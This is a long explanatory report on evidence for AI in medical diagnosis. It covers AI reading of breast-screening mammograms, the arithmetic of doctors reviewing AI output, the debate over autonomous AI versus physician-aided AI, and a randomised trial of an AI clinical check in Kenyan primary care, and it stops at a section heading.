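Replacing the second reader may still be a good decision, because a programme short of radiologists can use the freed hours to clear a backlog or to see women whose scans look suspicious. The effect on jobs is less certain than in radiology as a whole. Screening programmes decide whom to invite and how often, so cheaper readings don't bring in more women by themselves. Under the formula used earlier, a programme that cuts readings per woman by 44% would have to screen 79% more women to keep its readers as busy. Guidelines have recently extended screening to women in their forties and early seventies, which will provide some of that increase. The UK invites women every three years and would need 50% more mammograms if it invited them every two.

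### The UK trial

A much larger UK trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), is testing whether the Swedish result holds elsewhere. It is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, and the government is spending £11 million on it.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, sets out three arrangements:

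- **Two readers:** two experts read each mammogram without AI, as now.
- **AI as second reader:** one expert reads the mammogram and the software then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- **AI as sorter:** the software reads first. One expert reads the scans with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood, all of them knowing the software's result.

Human experts settle disagreements in every group. Each centre uses one AI product and all three arrangements, with the arrangement chosen at random for each clinic day. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that there are five products, so the trial should also show whether the benefit depends on the product.

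The researchers will call AI better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on MASAI, and they will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They will also track interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the women's next screening, which should help show whether finding more cancers early is useful. Enrolment runs from May 2026 to November 2028, according to the registry, and the first analysis will come before the interval cancer results are available.

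The registry lists "replacing the second reader with AI" among the trial's objectives, but University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI "helps the NHS expert(s) by also looking for signs of cancer". Women can opt out, and they might reasonably want to know that the AI replaces a second expert.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) is more open about saving labour, but it states as fact that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", which the trial is meant to test. It says success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. The UK carries out about 2.1 million screens a year, so replacing every second reader would save 2.1 million readings. To free 200 people working 1,600 hours a year, each reading would have to take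 about nine minutes, far longer than a routine screening mammogram needs. The department more likely means that hundreds of people would each have part of their working week freed.

### Letting AI read first and alone

At a Crain's New York Business forum on March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, went further, saying that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if they took on the regulatory challenge. Under his proposal, AI would read each mammogram first, and radiologists would check only those flagged as abnormal. Katz expected major savings and better access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

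Katz would reduce the number of radiologists reading most women's scans from one to none, a bigger step than the reduction from two to one in the Swedish MASAI trial. For illustration, the table uses an assumed rate of one scan in ten that AI would call abnormal. It again leaves out disagreements.

| Arrangement | Radiologists' readings per 100,000 women | Women whose scan no radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
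| Double reading | 200,000 | 0 |
| AI-supported reading in MASAI | 112,000 | 0 |
| AI as second reader | 100,000 | 0 |
| One radiologist, as is usual in the US | 100,000 | 0 |
| AI first, radiologist for abnormal scans | 10,000 | 90,000 |

The evidence offered at the forum was thin. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* attributes the figures to another speaker, David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in Westchester. He said his network's AI was "actually better than human beings", and that a negative result for a woman not at high risk was wrong only about three times in 10,000. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) credits the first remark to Katz.)

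Breast cancer is rare among women at screening, so Lubarsky's figure of three in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds. In MASAI's double-reading group, a program that called every mammogram normal would have been wrong only about 67 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure is also hard to compare with other results. About 18 women in 10,000 in the same MASAI group had an interval cancer. If he was counting interval cancers, his software would be six times better than two Swedish radiologists, which is difficult to believe. He may have followed the women for a shorter time, or counted only cancers that a radiologist found on the same scan.

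Some of the better evidence favours Katz. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. But two radiologists also read those scans, so no woman was cleared by AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans that AI rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% fewer readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds 500 cancers among 100,000 women, that is 13 or 14 missed.

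AI could also catch cancers that radiologists miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at the AI scores of 1,254 cancers. Of the 949 that radiologists had found at screening, 69 scored below 10, so radiologists who saw only the top-scoring scans would have missed them. But 122 of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a clear screening result, had scored 10. Katz's plan would find more cancers than double reading did in this sample if the score led radiologists to recognise more than 69 of those 122. Nobody knows whether it would, since some of the cancers may have been barely visible.

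A cautious hospital could let AI clear scans without a radiologist only when they have the lowest score. In the Norwegian sample, this would have missed three of the 949 cancers but spared radiologists only 22% of the scans.

### The replies

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Some women would certainly be harmed, because every way of reading mammograms, including double reading, misses cancers. The important question is whether AI-only reads would harm more women than double reading does, and the Norwegian and Swedish figures don't justify either Suhail's certainty or Lubarsky's.

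The Doctors Council (2026), the union for physicians in Katz's hospitals, asked the leadership "to value healers over algorithms". It said it welcomes technology that strengthens physicians' expertise without replacing it. The statement includes no evidence about how well AI reads mammograms.

Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's public health system, argued that replacing radiologists would save little. AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from an American Roentgen Ray Society meeting in April, gives his figures. Radiologists' labour accounts for less than 1% of a $9.2 billion budget, and the county expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save at most $92 million, under 8% of the deficit, before paying for the software. This is the strongest reply to the claim that AI would rescue public hospitals' finances. It's weaker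 against the claim about access, because even a fraction of $92 million would pay for many mammograms.

Brunner also said the technology isn't ready, citing hallucinations among other problems. Hallucination, or inventing facts, is mainly a weakness of programs that write text, and software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 has different weaknesses.

### What a trial of Katz's plan would have to measure

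Neither MASAI nor EDITH can settle the argument, because a human reads every scan in both. A trial of Katz's plan would have to assign women at random to AI-first reading or to the usual single radiologist. If no radiologist looks at a scan the AI has cleared, a missed cancer comes to light only when the woman develops symptoms or has her next mammogram. The main outcome would therefore have to be interval cancers, including how advanced they were, over at least two years. MASAI needed about 106,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and did so only narrowly.

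Checking a sample of cleared scans would be quicker but not very informative. If AI wrongly cleared three scans in every 10,000, a sample of 10,000 cleared scans would contain about three mistakes, and radiologists would overlook some of those.

The trial would have to count false alarms separately, and European results are a poor guide to them. In the data of Lehman and colleagues, US radiologists working without software had a specificity of 91.4%, or about 86 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in MASAI. AI-first reading might spare many American women a needless recall. It might also change how radiologists judge scans. If AI sent them a tenth of all scans, including nearly all of the cancers, about one in 20 of the scans they read would show cancer instead of one in 200.

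The Danish researchers had to leave out 5% of mammograms because the image data were inadequate, and EDITH's software can't read some scans of women with breast implants. EDITH sends those scans to two human readers but still counts the women in the AI group. A US trial should do the same, because this gives a fairer picture of how the arrangement would work in practice.

Software updates are another difficulty. Norwegian researchers compared two versions of the program used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. The update made the program's results match radiologists' more closely without making it better at finding the cancers they miss. A hospital that relied on a trial of one version would need new evidence before letting the next one clear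 scans alone.

Since Katz's case rests partly on access, the trial would also have to record how many women were screened, how long they waited for results and follow-up tests, and what the screening and follow-up cost. A hospital could save money on reading and still be unable to screen more women if it lacked the staff or machines to take more mammograms.

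## Doctors using AI compared with AI alone

A doctor who reviews an AI's answers corrects some of its mistakes but also overrules it in some cases where it was right. The balance between the two determines whether a radiologist's check makes patients safer, as critics of Katz's plan assume, or harms them.

### When a doctor's review helps

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A doctor reviews every answer, corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *s* of the right ones. The doctor-AI team is then right in this share of cases:

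*a* + *r*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

The review helps only if *r*(1 − *a*) is larger than *sa*. An AI that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 98%, the doctor must be more than 49 times as likely. The last column of the table assumes a doctor who corrects half of the AI's mistakes.

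| AI's accuracy | *r* must be more than | Right answers the doctor can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times *s* | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 times *s* | 5.6% |
| 98% | 49 times *s* | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 times *s* | 0.05% |

So a doctor with the same skill can improve the results of one AI and worsen those of a better one, though the harm can be small. A doctor who approves everything has an *r* and an *s* of zero, so the team scores exactly what the AI scores but also uses the doctor's time.

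The formula counts all mistakes equally, though a missed cancer usually matters more to a hospital than a false alarm. When a case has many possible diagnoses, *r* covers only the times the doctor replaces a wrong diagnosis with the right one.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which cases the doctor reviews. For example, an AI might be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, with 98% accuracy in the 800 where its confidence is high and 58% in the 200 where it is low. A doctor might correct 40% of the errors she reviews and overturn 10% of the right answers. If she reviewed every case, she would fix 40 errors and introduce 90, leaving 850 right answers. If she reviewed only the 200 low-confidence cases, she would fix about 34 errors and introduce about 12, leaving about 922 right answers.

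Researchers can rarely determine *r* and *s* from hospital records. In the study of lung clots described earlier, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with the program on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. But only an independent check of the diagnosis could show which decisions to overrule the program were correct.

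### How radiologists used an AI's predictions

An experiment by economists did have such a check. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each condition, or both. Some radiologists judged the same patients under all four arrangements, at least two weeks apart. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

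The AI program, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to the program's and they spent 4% longer on each patient. Seeing the clinical history, which the program didn't have, made them slightly more accurate.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the program gave a condition a very low probability and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information shouldn't hurt anyone's performance if they use it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues worked out how the radiologists were combining the program's evidence with their own.

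The radiologists gave the program's evidence far too little weight. Someone who reasoned perfectly would give each source a weight of 1, applied to the logarithm of the odds. The radiologists gave 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the program's. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the program supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by eight. The correct conclusion is odds of two to one, or 67%. With the measured weights, she would arrive at 34%.

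Radiologists also treated the program's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 50%. The program puts it at 30%. Because that is well above the usual rate, she takes it as support and raises her estimate. But if the program analysed the same shadow and still produced a lower figure than hers, she should probably lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this mistake pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

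Giving the program's advice too little weight is the opposite of automation bias, which seems to have misled doctors in the 2004 mammogram experiment. Results also varied among the radiologists. About 48% did better with the AI, and neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones would.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI", and favour giving each case to one or the other. The AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it was confident, and radiologists did better without seeing its prediction when it was unsure. The number of cases that should go to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy patches in the lung, the AI would decide nearly all cases if a miss cost less than $100, but radiologists would take part in 51% of cases if the cost were high enough.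 Most of those radiologists would not see the AI's output.

This is good evidence about an older program that supplies only probabilities, used by radiologists who had seen just 50 examples of its output. It's weaker evidence that radiologists and AI can't be combined effectively. The researchers estimated that someone who correctly weighed both the program's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the program alone. Moehring suggested two ways to achieve this in an interview with MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy. People could be trained to reason better about probabilities, or the AI could be trained to concentrate on what people overlook, even if that makes it less accurate by itself.

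Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI can replace radiologists on particular cases and still complement them in the job as a whole, so the conclusion does not mean that hospitals need fewer radiologists.

In the follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without an estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

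| Who decided | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people alone for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people who saw its estimate for the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than using either alone, but showing people the AI's estimates for their share barely improved the results. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's estimate was uncertain. Unlike the radiologists, they gave the AI's evidence nearly the right weight and were overconfident in their own evidence.

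In August 2026 the researchers used these results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model. The model alone got 86.4% of the statements right. They predicted that people who saw its estimates would get 83.0% right, and that the best division of the work between people and AI would get 86.7%. With GPT-4o, people who saw the estimates had done about as well as the AI alone, so leaving every decision to people loses more accuracy as the AI improves, as the formula implies. The prediction assumes that people would treat a given level of AI confidence as they did in 2024.

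The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86%. The same problem would arise in medicine, where the answer key is often expert opinion. A program better than the experts would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them.

### Doctors who consulted a language model

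CheXpert gives a doctor a number, but a large language model (LLM), an AI trained on text, can discuss the case with her, which might make it a better partner. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in this role in late 2023. They gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

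The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% is a score for a written answer, with points for listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. People often misquote it as the share of diagnoses GPT-4 got right. An LLM writes such answers quickly and thoroughly, while a doctor with ten minutes for each case may leave out things she knows. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's instructions beforehand, whereas seven of the 25 doctors who could use it had used an LLM once at most. The result for GPT-4 alone is based on three attempts at six cases. It scored 16 points higher than doctors without it, but the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

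The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, partly because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI can do today. A later trial got a better result from the same model, which also weakens the first trial as a guide to how doctors treat good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes this later trial, which used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, then the AI compared the two opinions and commented on where they disagreed. Seventy clinicians took part. They scored 85% when the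 AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for those with only the usual sources. The scores were not statistically different from those of the AI alone.

Much of the gap in the first trial therefore probably came from how the doctors used GPT-4, and better design can close it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors choosing what to do next for a patient, those with GPT-4 scored roughly six points higher than those without. These trials support giving LLMs to doctors who will make the decision anyway, but not the stronger claim that a doctor with an LLM does better than the LLM alone.

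### What happens across many experiments

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Vaccaro and colleagues. They compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI, but hurt where the AI was better. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no clear difference.

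The meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Its results therefore apply more to people and AI in general than to doctors. It also used a demanding standard, comparing each team with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. A team can fall short of that standard and still do better than the doctor working alone.

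*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 clinical studies, found a milder version of the same pattern. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, especially when they look at the case and the AI's output together, but that teams rarely did better than both the clinician and the AI. The two reviews differ on how teams compare with AI alone, although Medical Economics treats their conclusions as similar. In the clinical studies, teams did no better than AI alone, which would make a doctor's review a waste of her time. In the general experiments, adding a person to a superior AI made the results worse, which in a clinic would harm patients.

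Some combinations of doctors and AI are more accurate than either alone. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 2,100 cases and 40,000 diagnoses from doctors and five LLMs. Pooled diagnoses from both groups were more accurate than those from either group because doctors and AI made different mistakes. The researchers combined diagnoses made separately, so no doctor could overrule the AI. This suggests that doctors know things the AI doesn't, and that some of this knowledge is lost when a doctor makes the final decision. However, pooling needs several opinions on each case, which few clinics could afford routinely.

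Doctors may have less to add to newer systems. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Medical Economics describes an early comparison on 56 difficult cases, in which the system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The comparison was unfair to the physicians, who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

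The physicians would probably have done better with reference books, but if the AI still did much better than they did, a doctor using such a system would have to defer to it most of the time. Suppose an AI is right on 83% of a set of very hard cases and a doctor is right on 36%. Suppose also that her diagnosis is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong, and that she never abandons a correct diagnosis of her own.

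The doctor would then correct 36% of the AI's errors, or about 6% of all cases. To do better than the AI alone, she could overturn only about 7% of its correct diagnoses. Working alone, she would have disagreed with 64% of those correct diagnoses, so she would have to accept the AI's answer in nearly nine out of ten of these disagreements. If the AI were right in 80% of cases and the doctor in 47%, she would have to accept it in nearly eight out of ten.

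That may be achievable, since recognising a good diagnosis is easier than thinking of one. But cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for doctors too, so the doctor would probably correct fewer of the AI's failures than we assumed in this calculation.

### The argument that AI alone will be best

On August 17, 2026, JAMA, the AMA's own journal, published the most prominent argument against the AMA's position, the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* It names five cognitive tasks at which LLMs already match or outperform doctors:

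- drawing relevant information out of a patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

According to an essay in Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The essay also cites simulated consultations with Google's AMIE and a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. These patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

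The essay's most contested claim is that a doctor who reviews the AI's work will make it worse. Its first author, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, explained his reasoning in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026). If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The last row of the table above shows this case, and the arithmetic is right. Whether it describes real doctors depends on how often they would still overrule such an AI.

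The essay gives two reasons to think doctors would reject the AI's advice too often. One is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, which would leave doctors less able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

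Radiologists gave CheXpert little weight, which fits with algorithm aversion. But radiologists in the lung-clot study rejected fewer of the program's findings as they got used to it, and doctors may well stop overruling an AI that is almost always right. Their review would then do little harm or good, and the hospital would be paying them just to sign off on the AI's findings.

The essay uses chess as a model of how medicine could develop. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the best programs had surpassed the best such teams. Chess shows that the advantage of teams can be temporary, but it is a poor guide to when doctors might lose that advantage. A chess program has complete information about the board, while medical software often lacks facts that a doctor could find out by examining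 the patient.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This commits them to little, because one narrow workflow would count as "some".

They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for instance on cases with unusual features. They also concede that deliberate attempts to trip up LLMs still produce unpredictable behaviour, and that robots can't yet perform surgery, deliver babies or do colonoscopies by themselves. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay makes an exception for radiology, on the grounds that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there and the two work best together.

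According to epocrates, the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it relies on the GPT-4 trial for its evidence about doctors who use AI. Treating older models' results differently has some logic, since a newer model would probably beat doctors if an older one did, but might also beat them where the older one lost. That reasoning applies only to the accuracy of AI alone. How well doctors use AI also depends on training and design, and the later GPT-4 trial shows that their use of it can improve quickly.

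Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The other two are Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. When people complained about this, the oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That's a fair criticism of JAMA, but it doesn't reduce the Khoslas' financial interest. That interest gives readers reason to check which studies the essay left out, though its arithmetic is correct.

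### Wachter's "economy class"

The essay is framed as a reply to Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. According to the essay, Wachter predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

Wachter's comparison of AI-only care to economy class could mean that it is equally accurate but less pleasant, since economy passengers land at the same time as those in first class. In that case, his disagreement with the essay is small. If he means that AI-only care gets more diagnoses wrong, his argument depends on doctors correcting more of the AI's mistakes than they add mistakes of their own.

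They are most likely to do so when they know something that the AI doesn't. In the chest X-ray experiment, the doctors had the clinical history and the AI didn't, but an LLM with access to the patient's records can now read it too. It is harder to give an AI what a doctor learns by examining a patient or noticing that he is vague about his drinking. Wachter's prediction is therefore more plausible for a doctor who sees the patient than for one who only reviews the AI's conclusions.

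For someone who can't get an appointment, the choice is between AI and no care, so it doesn't matter much whether doctors using AI do better than AI alone.

### Simulated patients, outcomes and responsibility

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that none of the essay's studies took place in real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel largely agrees. He told Southwick that few studies had used real clinical situations, which he blamed on a lack of rules about liability, regulation and payment. He also said that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, which leaves no reliable figure to compare an AI's error rate with.

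A commenter on Prasad's post explains why simulations could favour AI. In a written case, a human expert has already gathered the facts, checked them and left out confusing details. A doctor who reviews the AI's answer then has few mistakes to catch, because she would be best at catching factual errors, and the expert has already removed most of those. In the formula, tidy cases raise *a* and lower *r*. The commenter cites a study of 2,400 real patients by Hager and colleagues, in which models did much worse once they had to gather the information themselves, and an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in the clinical material. Leading models repeated or elaborated on that detail in 50% to 82% of their answers.

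Part of this objection would not apply to better models. Hager's study predates the models that reason at length before answering, and MAI-DxO requests information instead of receiving it all at once. The comment's author recalls a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening, and a good model should detect that contradiction. It may not detect a wrong diagnosis that was copied into every later note, but neither will a doctor who only reads the same record. To find the error, someone has to question the patient again or repeat the test.

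Improving the models cannot show that simulated results carry over to real patients. Hospitals could start to test this without letting AI treat anyone, by recording its answers on real cases and later comparing them with the final diagnoses. If some doctors saw those answers and others didn't, the study could also measure how often doctors corrected the AI and how often they wrongly overruled it.

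Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that most of the evidence measures processes, such as choosing the right test or following a guideline, rather than what happened to patients. Hospitals spent decades trying to improve care by improving processes, and found that some widely used process measures had little to do with patients' health. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an LLM improved diagnoses and treatment plans on paper but did not reduce treatment failures.

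This is the strongest of the replies, and only trials that follow patients can answer it, however accurate the models become. But it counts just as much against the AMA's position. The AI in the Kenyan clinics was assisting clinicians, so the trial's result is disappointing for assistive AI and doesn't test AI alone. Most studies in which doctors do better with AI also measure processes rather than patient outcomes. Ranji implicitly accepts this, since he asks for real-world comparisons before anyone replaces either clinicians or clinician-AI teams.

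The AMA's reply was mostly about the doctor's role. John Whyte, its chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, and their wishes matter, but they aren't evidence of accuracy and could change if patients learned the AI made fewer mistakes. The AMA's framework from the same week, which Southwick quotes, says physicians "remain responsible" for weighing evidence, uncertainty and each patient's preferences.

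Better models can't settle who is responsible for errors, because even an AI that is right 99.9% of the time is wrong about one patient in 1,000. But a doctor can be responsible for a system's results without deciding every case, as the director of a hospital laboratory is. Making her responsible for each decision could lower accuracy if fear of a lawsuit led her to overrule the AI whenever it found nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this kind of habit among the radiologists in their experiment and didn't find it. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, the radiologists lowered their estimates of how likely the condition was. However, the experiment used past patients, so the radiologists couldn't have been sued over their answers.

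Emanuel accepts that the law will have to change before AI can work alone on a large scale. He also expects the public to be "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If he is right, hospitals may keep a doctor in charge of some decisions even after trials show that patients would do better if AI made them alone.

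## An AI safety check in Kenyan primary care

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites tested AI Consult, assistive software that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Penda clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. Without the AI, most of these patients would still see a clinical officer rather than a doctor.

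### How the check works

Officers type their notes into an electronic record. Whenever an officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns one of three signals:

- **Green:** the AI has found no problem.
- **Yellow:** the AI has a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** the AI has a serious concern, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

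Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

The timing of the alerts matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often told the patient the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast.

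An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when an officer pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but officers often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to press the button.

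Officers who did run the AI check often ignored its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 such visits and found that the officer changed nothing in 62% of them. Officers acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. The 58% is less alarming than it looks because officers could "follow" some harmful advice by doing nothing. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen.

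### The study by Penda and OpenAI

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the AI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After officers had a month to get used to the tool, those with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without.

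The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These rates are rough, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

The improvement did not come from the software alone. In the first month, officers with AI left red alerts unresolved about as often as the other officers, for whom the software ran silently. Treatment errors fell by only 4% that month, which could easily be chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

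Officers with AI also began to trigger fewer red alerts on the first check, from 45% of visits to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the officers were learning to avoid mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But the officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Testing them without the AI would help distinguish these explanations.

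In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the visits, so the result needed a more independent test.

### The randomised trial

That test ran from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine, describes the cluster-randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted each one in the group of the officer who treated them.

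The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians who did not know which officers had AI then judged each reported event.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. But the trial was not completely independent. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and that two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

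Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

News coverage of the trial could therefore give opposite impressions. NPR reported a 23% decrease in failures, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% and 2.0%. Both said the difference was not significant.

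### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

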